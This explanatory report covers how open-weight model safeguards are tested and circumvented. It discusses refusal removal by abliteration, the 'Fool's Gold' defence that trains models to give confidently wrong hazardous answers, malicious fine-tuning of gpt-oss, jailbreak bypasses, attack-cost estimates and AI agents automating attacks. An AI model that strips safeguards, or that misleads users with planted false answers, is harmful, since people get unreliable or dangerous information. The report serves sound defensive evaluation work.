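**minimise D(edit(θ)) + R(θ) + 2 · K(θ)**

Here edit(θ) means the weights after a simulated abliteration. The penalty D is low when the edited model responds to a dangerous question with a prepared false answer, which looks genuine but has a critical detail wrong. R is low when the unedited model still refuses such questions, and K is low when it answers harmless requests as the original did.

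The second stage attacks the model again, samples its new answers and trains the model to prefer flawed answers to working ones. Both stages are necessary. When Russinovich skipped the first stage, only 4.7% of one model's answers had fatal flaws.

One experiment tested the principle with a harmless marker word. A model that learned the word during simulated attacks produced it 0.55% of the time before a real attack and 99.98% of the time afterwards. A model that learned it through ordinary training produced it 78.31% of the time before the attack and 0.14% afterwards. A developer can therefore make a behaviour appear after tampering while keeping it almost entirely out of the released version.

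### How often the answers were wrong

Russinovich tested eight models on dangerous questions about chemistry and biology. In the seven that met his criteria, 51–90% of answers after abliteration had at least one fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail and a layperson wouldn't know why. In the eighth, only 20% did. Undefended models also make serious mistakes, so comparing these rates with theirs matters as much as the rates themselves.

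| Model | Fatal flaws with Fool's Gold | Fatal flaws without it | Usable procedures recovered from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% | 62.5% |

An AI judge produced these flaw rates. When a human expert reviewed a sample without knowing the judge's verdicts, the expert found more flaws in the answers that the judge had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit of the defence, though the estimate remains positive for the models the review covered.

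### Who can tell that an answer is wrong

A naive attacker who asks the defended Qwen3-14B a dangerous question once gets a fatally flawed answer about nine times in ten. The answer is fluent and confident, and asking the model to check its own work doesn't help. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had trouble with plausible mistakes even when no developer had planted them.

Someone who removes the model's refusals and shares it might not notice anything wrong either. After abliteration, the defended models usually scored almost as well as undefended ones on tests of how convincing an answer looks, such as StrongREJECT. A faulty copy could therefore spread to thousands of people and give them all unreliable answers.

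A more patient attacker can combine the most common details from 64 answers. On Qwen3-14B, this worked for only 2 of 24 questions, and the attacker wouldn't know which results to trust. In a larger test with 74 questions, an attacker who accepted only results with clear agreement would have accepted 15 procedures, 10 of which contained a false critical detail.

An attacker able to check half of the critical details would get a correct procedure for 16.1% of the questions. Checking every detail would raise this to at most 41.7%, because in 64 attempts the model never produced the correct value for about a fifth of the details. An expert who already knows the missing values, or can look them up, could fill them in, so a defended model that can mislead a beginner can still give an expert a useful draft.

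An attacker's skill with models does little to make up for a lack of subject knowledge. Russinovich tried several other versions of the refusal-removing edit on Qwen3-14B, and at least 91% of the model's answers still had fatal flaws. Further training that rewarded the model for complying, without checking whether its answers were true, also left more than half of them flawed.

Correct information was much more effective. Fine-tuning on hazardous answers from a different, unprotected model cut the flaw rate from 83.4% to 29.5%, while the same training with deliberately false answers had no such effect. The repaired model still got only 38% of critical details right, compared with about 53% for an undefended version of the same model. An attacker with access to an unprotected model might do better to use it directly, unless the defended model is much more capable.

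An attacker doesn't always need expertise to defeat this defence. On Qwen3.5-27B, combining 64 answers recovered a usable procedure for 62.5% of the questions. The attacker could also tell which results to trust, because all 13 with clear agreement were correct. A developer would need to run this test on its own model, because the correct details may be easy to recover even when many answers are flawed.

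Fool's Gold also does not protect against jailbreaks. In one test, the defended Qwen3-14B refused only 1.7% of jailbroken requests, and its answers were no more likely to be flawed than those of the undefended model. A naive attacker can therefore bypass the defence by copying a working jailbreak prompt from a forum, even without knowing that the defence exists.

### The need for secrecy and the risk to other users

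Fool's Gold works only while the original model stays private, because an attacker could otherwise use the original. Publishing the base model, the version before post-training, would probably also weaken the defence, because the base model has much of the same knowledge and none of the planted errors. Russinovich ran his experiments on models that were already public, so his defended versions demonstrate the method but would not protect those models.

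False answers can also reach people who mean no harm. Someone may download a stripped model to write fiction or study security without knowing that a developer trained it to mislead attackers. On Qwen3-14B, the errors also spread beyond the subjects used in training to other kinds of harmful instructions that involve a procedure.

In some models, the defence affected answers to harmless questions even without an attack. When asked about ordinary laboratory protocols, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong answer roughly five percentage points more often than the original model.

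A corrupted procedure can be dangerous even if it fails to produce a working weapon. An altered quantity or temperature might cause a fire or release a toxic gas, which could injure neighbours as well as the attacker. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models contained changes that might increase the danger, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

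Russinovich has not released any of the defended models. He says a release would need a clear warning that altered copies may give confident but false answers. Attackers could read the warning too, but they still wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

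## Testing a model against each class of attacker

A developer can test a model's safeguards before release by attacking the model as the expected attackers would. The result means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried, because a safeguard that withstands one engineer for an afternoon may fail within a week. The developer therefore needs a written plan that states which attacker each test represents.

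### A test plan in six steps

The developer should write the whole plan, including its last step, before running any tests:

1. Describe the attacker, including their aim, their knowledge of the subject and what they know about the safeguard.
2. Set the budget and the allowed means, such as money, time, number of attempts, training data and help from other models.
3. Test the model as released, with plain requests and with the jailbreaks this attacker could find or devise.
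4. Tamper with copies of the model within the budget, and measure what the most capable copy can do.
5. Run the same tests on the strongest models that anyone can already download.
6. Name the result that would stop the release.

Most published safety tests stop at step 3. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also considers malicious fine-tuning necessary for a worst-case assessment, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

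Suppose a developer is worried about an informed attacker with $50,000 and a month to spend. The developer might decide to withhold the weights if the best tampered copy outscores experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, or if it beats the best public model by more than ten percentage points. The developer could use the first threshold to catch a dangerous model even if similar ones were already public, and the second to catch a large jump in ability.

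The test also needs enough questions to support the rule. One of the biology tests that OpenAI uses has 52 questions. A score of 36% on it has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so whether a model stayed within a ten-point limit would depend mostly on chance. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 350 questions.

Test results can also go out of date before release. The framework recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the post-training, the architecture, the model's tools or the form of release.

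### The effort each class requires

| Class | What the test must imitate | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attacker | Someone with public jailbreaks, ready-made tools, stripped copies and under $1,000 | Current ready-made methods fail, or give a beginner nothing useful | Whether next month's tools will work |
| Informed attacker | Specialists who know the defence, change methods when one fails and spend the whole stated budget | This team could not recover the capability for that budget | Whether a different team, a new method or more money would succeed |
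| State-level adversary | An organisation that has already removed every safeguard | The model adds little to what a state could build or obtain | What states already have in secret |

To test a model against naive attackers, a developer should have specialists remove its safeguards, then give that copy to beginners and measure how much it helps them with a harmless stand-in task. The framework describes four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools to well-resourced groups that could rival a developer's own team. It treats the interaction between them as more important than any one alone, since beginners can download models whose safeguards specialists have removed. If the developer tested only whether beginners could remove the safeguards themselves, a failure would show only that they need someone else to do it.

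Testers standing in for informed attackers should know everything about the defence that a determined outsider could find out. They should report their best run rather than their average.

A developer can't imitate a thousand specialists working for years, so it is more useful to ask what a state would gain from the model once its safeguards were gone. Even this can be hard to determine. Zhang notes that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still couldn't confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

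### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The best public example of such a test is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

The OpenAI team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of, say, several million dollars. This attacker could do substantial further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, which puts the attacker near the top of the informed class. The team used OpenAI's own training systems, which few such attackers could match.

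The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability. The team then trained a separate copy for each subject. The biology copy practised with a web browser and specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity copy practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

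For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. They tested o3 on biology without its refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

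### The results in biology

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts and level with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores and about level with Kimi K2 |
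| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts and clearly above the other open models |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer any of them. After fine-tuning, it outscored the experts, so the original score did not measure its knowledge.

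The fine-tuned copy beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. That lead may be noise, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version, puts o3 ahead on that test too. On four other tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned copy averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

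### The results in cybersecurity

Training made much less difference to hacking. Wallace and colleagues used one set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level ones for the final score, so the model couldn't gain from practising on them. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, neither model completed a single attack unaided.

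The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. None of the other methods the team tried raised the scores by more than four points.

Attackers can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula:

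**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means the model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way. With invented figures of p = 5% and 12 attempts, the chance of success is 46% when α is 1 and 16% when α is 0.5.

The team used this method to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably couldn't. A test plan should therefore set the number of attempts to suit the attacker's situation.

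### OpenAI's conclusion and its reviewers

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the model had not reached High in either subject, even after fine-tuning. These findings contributed to the decision to release it.

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three open rivals, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Other weaknesses in the study make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The training data were limited, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The "worst case" in the paper's title is therefore one strong team's estimate, which a later team could exceed.

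OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, under terms that limited its review to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's public account, and asked METR to remove one passage.

The review still led OpenAI to fix ProtocolQA, an early version of which had overestimated the models' performance, and to run every model again. This was important because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

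METR had less success finding out what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for High in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether gpt-oss passed easily or barely.

METR also points out that the study excluded the case of a biology start-up that might retrain gpt-oss heavily for honest reasons and publish the result. This would give everyone a more capable model than OpenAI had tested, so a developer who expects wide commercial use should consider a larger budget than the one it assigns to criminals.

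### Full-access audits

METR reviewed another team's methods and results. In a full-access audit, outsiders receive the model's weights, so they can examine its internal activity and tamper with it themselves. AISI considers these audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with curating the training data, because testing only a model's inputs and outputs can't reveal what it would do once modified.

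Such an audit is especially useful for a new defence, because earlier defences did much worse in outsiders' tests than in their inventors' own. Anyone can do the same audit once the weights are public, but by then the developer can't act on a bad result.

### Why the gpt-oss result has aged

OpenAI based its case for release on the findings that gpt-oss stayed below High and that similar open models already existed. A developer releasing a leading model in late 2026 can't assume that its model will also stay below High. OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and the best open models now match closed models much newer than that one. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.

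In cybersecurity, TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a later test by British and American government agencies. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. The agencies used different networks than OpenAI did, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a developer can no longer expect an open model to score zero.

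The second finding is easier to reproduce because stronger public models make any new release look like a smaller step. The plan therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison, as Wallace and colleagues also advise.

The baseline should also suit the capability being tested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber exploits, so the model with the best overall score may be a weak baseline for hacking tests.

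### Tests of models from 2026

Developers have since published some useful tests, but none of those described below repeats OpenAI's attempt to make its own model as dangerous as possible.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing code. Meta compared it with gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, and gave each model ten attempts at each hacking task, with up to 15 minutes per attempt. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level challenges, while the others solved 7 to 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Code World Model also scored no higher than the others in biology, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

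Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledges that a fuller evaluation would include such training, and plans to try it. The comparison is still informative, since the older models were already public and attackers could fine-tune those too. But it can't show how much Code World Model would improve if an informed attacker fine-tuned it.

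Moonshot's published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro also predate any malicious fine-tuning. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 9 November 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a trivial bypass.

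### How few developers report tampering tests

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned curating the training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only one, for gpt-oss, described any test of tampering. They found no such test reported for any of the image and video models they examined.

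The survey covers models available by October 2025, and developers may run tests that they don't publish. Practice may also be improving. The report on Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of the nine that did not mention tampering tests, but a year later Z.ai co-wrote the framework that recommends simulated attacks and full-access audits. Z.ai also let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

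Developers have no standard procedure for these tests. Casper and colleagues note that attacks can be measured in training steps, data, computing or effort, and that no existing set of tests covers every kind of tampering. They worry that these gaps let harmful abilities go unnoticed and reward developers for superficial safeguards that happen to pass the chosen test.

### Common errors in test design

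Testing only the unmodified model does not distinguish refusal from inability, as the zero on OpenAI's long-form biology questions shows. Refusals can also be hard to spot. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge without attempting it, which may have contributed to its score of zero on the hardest challenges. Testers should read a sample of failures and record whether the model refused, made a mistake or made no real attempt.

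Even testers who tamper with a model often stop too soon, and TamperBench's automated search helps them avoid this mistake. Testers can't try every possible attack, but they can report how the results changed as they spent more. If the attack's score was still rising when the money ran out, an attacker with a slightly larger budget would probably do better. A plateau is more reassuring, though a different method might still score higher.

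Another error is to treat an exam as a measure of real ability. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could carry out an experiment, and novices with AI did far better in written tests than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores may also be too high because the model has seen similar questions during training. OpenAI reduced this problem by asking scientists to write down protocols they had used that were not available online. An exam can also underestimate a model, particularly if the testers give it worse tools than an attacker would have. Meta's agents had only two basic programming tools, and Meta accepts that better ones might have revealed more ability.

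Testers can also exaggerate the danger by counting a copy that complies but is too damaged to be useful. Zloczower and colleagues don't count such a copy as a success for the attacker. A test should measure compliance and general capability on the same copy, because combined scores from different copies would describe a model that no attacker has.

The most misleading error is to report a test against naive attackers as a worst case. Meta states its assumption about attackers, but a reader who sees only its conclusion about risk could easily miss it. The attacker and the budget belong in the same sentence as the result. For example, a developer could write that "three engineers who knew the defence spent $50,000 over a month and did not get the model to outperform the best public one". Another team could then repeat the test with $500,000.

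## What a defence costs an attacker, and why states can pay

The circumvention cost of a weight-space defence is the money an attacker must spend to recover a capability that the defence withholds. It includes computing, training data, labour and failed attempts, although most of the estimates below cover only computing. This cost can be compared with an attacker's budget, so it is easier to tell from it than from a count of training steps whether the defence would stop a student, a gang or neither.

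### The $200 estimate

Deep Ignorance, the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, reported the strongest resistance. Its 10,000-step attack on a model of about 7 billion parameters took about 34 processor-hours. A rough estimate from 2026 puts the computing cost at $200, which implies a rental price of about $6 per processor-hour.

An efficient attacker might pay less. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,632 processor-hours to train a model on 550 billion tokens. The attack used 305 million tokens, 0.055% as many, so at the same efficiency it would have taken about nine processor-hours and cost a little over $50.

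Other errors could raise or lower the estimate. The filtered model still hadn't matched the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps, so full recovery by that route would cost more than $200. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the training text and the wages of whoever runs the attack. But Rosati and colleagues got a filtered model to match an unfiltered one on the training questions in only 293 steps, though it still did worse on unseen questions. If each of those steps cost the same as in the original estimate, the attack would cost about $6.

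The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Even at $2,000, one person with some savings could pay it.

### How the cost falls over time

Computing gets cheaper every year, while the released weights stay the same. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, a defence that must still cost at least B to break after t years has to cost this much on the day of release:

**C = B × rᵗ**

Suppose a developer wants three years of protection against attackers who can spend $10,000, to give other people time to prepare. If attack costs fall 1.4-fold a year, breaking the defence today must cost $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. If they fall 4.2-fold a year, it must cost about $740,000. These are about 137 and 3,700 times the $200 estimate.

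The 1.4-fold rate reflects only better hardware. The 4.2-fold rate also reflects an assumption that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, although it measured the price of running open models rather than training them.

Newer estimates suggest that the cost of training a model to a given level is falling faster. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to reach a given level falls about tenfold a year. Together, these rates imply that this cost falls about 15-fold a year.

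| What gets cheaper | Fall in cost per year | Cost to break today, to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, older rate | 1.4-fold | $27,000 |
| Hardware, rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | $33,000 |
| Hardware and software, older rates | 4.2-fold | $740,000 |
| Hardware and software, newer rates | 14.9-fold | $33 million |

The last row is very uncertain. Ho's 80% range for software runs from twofold to 50-fold a year, and published estimates for pretraining run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its title figure by assigning subjective weights to different levels of capability. Ho says that such estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that one critic's argument implies Ho's earlier estimate could be up to nine times too fast.

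The software rates may also not apply here, because they measure the cost of training a model from scratch, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes an old release must keep its design. Ho also cites evidence that some improvements matter mostly in large training runs. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one on a small computing budget and 26 times as efficient on a budget 30 times larger. A fine-tuning attack uses far less compute than pretraining, so it may miss much of this gain.

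Better data could still make fine-tuning cheaper, particularly if a newer model can write good training examples. But the hardware rate is probably a better guide to the cost of attacking a particular release than the faster rates, which apply to the cost of training a replacement.

### How the cost grows with model size

The $200 estimate is for a small model, and the best open models are hundreds of times larger. A simple formula for the effect of size is:

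**C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ**

C₀ is the known cost of attacking a model with N₀ parameters, N is the new model's parameter count, and k determines how fast the cost grows with size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

Training on a token takes compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a k of 1 means the attacker needs the same amount of text at every model size. If larger models relearn from less text, k is below 1.

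A model with 700 billion parameters is 100 times as large as the one in the $200 estimate. To reach the $27,000 target, 100ᵏ must be about 137, so k must be about 1.07. To reach $740,000, 100ᵏ must be about 3,700, so k must be about 1.78. For the $33 million target, k must be about 2.6.

Glarou and Jaggi's tests with medical text, on four model sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, give some idea of the real values. With filtering alone, the text needed to undo the defence fell from about 130,000 tokens at the smallest size to 100,000 at the largest. After allowing for the extra computing per token in larger models, k is about 0.9.

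Adding active suppression during pretraining raised the text needed from 390,000 tokens to 2.09 million, which gives a k of about 1.8. This result supports Casper and colleagues' suggestion that such methods might be stronger when applied during pretraining.

If k for filtering stayed at 0.9 from 7 billion to 700 billion parameters, the cost of the $200 attack would rise to about $12,600. That is above $10,000 at release, but hardware improvements alone would bring it below that within a year. A k of 1.8 would raise the cost to about $800,000, enough to meet the $740,000 target.

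But the suppression result started from far less than $200. At the efficiency of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, putting 2.09 million tokens through Glarou and Jaggi's largest model would take one processor about half a minute and cost about five cents. If that cost grew with a k of 1.8, it would reach only about $6,000 at 700 billion parameters. A developer therefore needs to know the starting cost as well as the rate of growth.

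Neither projection is reliable. The amount of text needed to undo suppression more than tripled between 224 million and 521 million parameters, then rose by only about a third when the model roughly doubled in size again. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression on the largest model. Their attacker only had to recover the ability to predict medical text, not to answer expert questions. They don't claim that the trend continues in larger models or holds for dangerous subjects.

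An earlier experiment found that model size can make filtering look both stronger and weaker. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also removed medical knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. With words and phrases removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30.

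The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, but the fine-tuning needed to close it shrank as a share of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's figures show the same decline. The text needed to undo suppression fell from about 0.017% of the pretraining text at the smallest size to 0.010% at the largest, even though the number of tokens rose. A larger defended model can therefore cost more to attack in dollars but less relative to the cost of pretraining it.

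### The limit set by training from scratch

A defence cannot cost an attacker more than training an equivalent model from scratch, because the attacker could do that instead. Each Deep Ignorance model took 15,632 processor-hours to train, which would cost about $94,000 at $6 an hour. Even a perfect defence could therefore raise the attacker's cost from $200 to at most $94,000.

That limit is falling too, and at 4.2-fold a year it would drop below $10,000 in about 19 months. No defence could reach the $740,000 target for a model this small, because training the whole model costs less than that.

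Larger models have a higher limit. If training costs fell 4.2-fold a year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years and less than $10,000 in five. A perfect defence on that model would meet the three-year target, but existing defences are far from perfect. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing knowledge after training.

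In practice, the most a defence can cost an attacker is probably less than the full cost of training a model. Pretraining covers many subjects, but an attacker may want help with only one. An attacker can also use distillation to copy an existing model. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing used to train the original.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which is about protecting images from AI editing, excludes attackers who train a replacement on the protected model's outputs, because "no weight-level defense can withstand it in principle". This kind of training, called distillation, works better against some defences than others. An attacker who distilled a filtered model would also copy the gaps in its knowledge, and would need another source for the missing facts. If somebody else publishes an equally capable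 model without the defence, the attacker doesn't need to train anything.

The framework also describes early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters so that the model runs only after authorised decryption. Nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model. If it worked, it might make tampering much more expensive, but an attacker could still train a replacement.

### Why states can pay

A state-level adversary can, by definition, afford to train a capable model of its own, and no weight-space defence could cost it more than that. In practice, breaking the defence would cost far less. If a model costs $100 million to train and undoing its defence takes 0.01% of that, the share that Glarou and Jaggi measured at their largest model size, the attacker would pay $10,000. A defence 1,000 times stronger would cost $10 million to break, which many governments could still afford.

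States also have advantages beyond their computing budgets. Lohn writes that nation-states have large teams, significant infrastructure and some of the world's most advanced and secretive capabilities. A state can have several teams attack the same defence and needs only one to succeed. A delay of a few months may not matter to a weapons programme that runs for years.

A state can also pass on a model it has repaired. Lohn notes that criminal groups sometimes include state hackers working on the side, and that the governments sheltering these groups may direct them. Such a group could get the repaired model without paying to circumvent the defence.

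A developer should therefore assume that a state will recover whatever a weight-space defence withholds. If its recovery would be dangerous, the developer has to rely on measures outside the model or keep the weights private.

### What a release gives a state

A state with its own frontier models may gain little from a released model, even if it can defeat every safeguard, because its own models are already as good or better. It may still learn something about its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe because their providers control and monitor access.

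Few states can match the leading companies' spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A government with $20 million and a few dozen engineers couldn't compete with that, but it could fine-tune and run a model that someone else paid to train. If the best open models stay only months behind closed ones, such a state gets much closer to the frontier than its budget would otherwise allow.

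A state also gains independence from foreign providers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, notes that open weights let organisations analyse private code locally and depend less on a few frontier providers. A government under sanctions might value this more than a low price, since no foreign company could read its prompts or close its account.

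Even when the weights are free, the organisation still pays for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. A cheap model that reports many false flaws can even raise the total cost, because people have to examine each one. According to the paper, open models will probably be most useful in the near term for parts of the work, such as filtering candidates or drafting patches.

The uplift also depends on the programme. Lohn suggests that low barriers to entry in cyber conflict may let a smaller, less advanced country threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. A capable open model could lower those barriers further. A chemical weapons programme with its own scientists and laboratories has less need for facts from a model, but might gain from faster planning and troubleshooting. Filtering would do little to prevent this, because the scientists could give the model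 their own documents.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. Meta said that this broke its ban on military use, but it could not take the weights back. Days later, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama. The ChatBIT case shows that a licence doesn't stop a foreign military from using a model, but it doesn't show how much Llama helped.

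### What developers say about states

Developers' safety policies say little about states. Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from twelve companies. Only Google DeepMind's explicitly named state actors as a threat, and only for cyberattacks. OpenAI's description of CBRN weapons threats referred to "non-state actors" and terrorists. Others described "well-resourced" groups, which might include states.

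Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes were inconclusive, and in February 2026 the company warned that a clear answer "may soon be difficult or impossible" to get with current methods. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic can still monitor its use and restrict access. The developer of an open model with the same result would have to decide before release whether to accept the risk permanently.

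The attacker OpenAI assumed in its study of gpt-oss is closer to a moderately resourced state in budget than in staff or equipment. A government programme might have classified data, weapons specialists and laboratories that OpenAI's testers lacked, so the study can't show how much the model would help such a programme.

### When an AI agent does the engineering

Naive and informed attackers differ in skill, and AI agents may soon provide much of that skill. A person who knows only how to run a ready-made tool is stuck when it fails. An agent might read the error, look up how the defence works, change the attack and try again. Its user would then be able to do much of what an informed attacker can, without understanding how it works.

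AI agents could remove much of the circumvention cost that estimates of computing costs leave out. Suppose an attacker needs ten attempts at $200 each and two weeks of an engineer's time at $5,000 a week. The total is $12,000, most of it wages. If an agent could do the engineer's work for $500, the total would fall to $2,500, even with the same defence and the same price of computing.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do this kind of work. O'Brien already uses them to run his experiments. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. TamperBench's automated search shows that software can already do some of the trial and error that makes an informed attacker dangerous.

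All of this evidence involves skilled people. O'Brien can recognise a badly designed experiment, the Codex contributors were already working on a professional codebase, and researchers built the TamperBench search. The novices in the biology trials often failed to spot a model's mistakes, and a beginner might likewise fail to notice when an agent wrongly reports that an attack succeeded.

Lack of subject knowledge is an even bigger obstacle. An agent that stripped the refusals from a model defended by Fool's Gold might miss the planted errors, just as its user would. Unless an agent knows the subject well enough to correct the errors, it is therefore more likely to help a naive attacker defeat defences that preserve refusals than defences that corrupt knowledge.

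An attacker who runs an open-weight agent with its refusals removed doesn't have to get past a provider's controls. Each capable release could therefore make the next one easier to attack, although agents don't give attackers a reason to do so.

A developer can measure this effect before release by giving beginners a capable agent, a copy of the defended weights and $1,000. Specialists then check whether the beginners have recovered a working capability or only stopped the model from refusing. If they have recovered the capability, the developer can no longer assume that the defence will stop naive attackers.

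## Protections outside the model

Nobody can recall published weights, but an attacker who has them usually needs other things too. Someone has to host the copy the attacker downloads and, if the model is large, rent out the computers to run it. A biological attack requires physical materials, a computer break-in requires a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, and a fraud requires a bank to send the money. Protections outside the model work at these points. An attacker can't remove them by editing the weights, and their operators can keep improving them after the model's release.

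Developers control almost none of the protections outside the model. Before relying on one, they need to know who runs it, whether any law requires it and which attackers it affects.

### Platforms that host stripped models

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million models when Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. The platform can interrupt an attack at its first step by taking down a model whose refusals have been removed. This mostly affects naive attackers, because an informed attacker can download the original model and remove the refusals without help.

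Hugging Face bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the *Hugging Face Content Policy* that ConductAtlas archived in August 2026. The company also requires users, before they upload anything, to minimise the risk that it could help someone make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It can delete files and suspend accounts.

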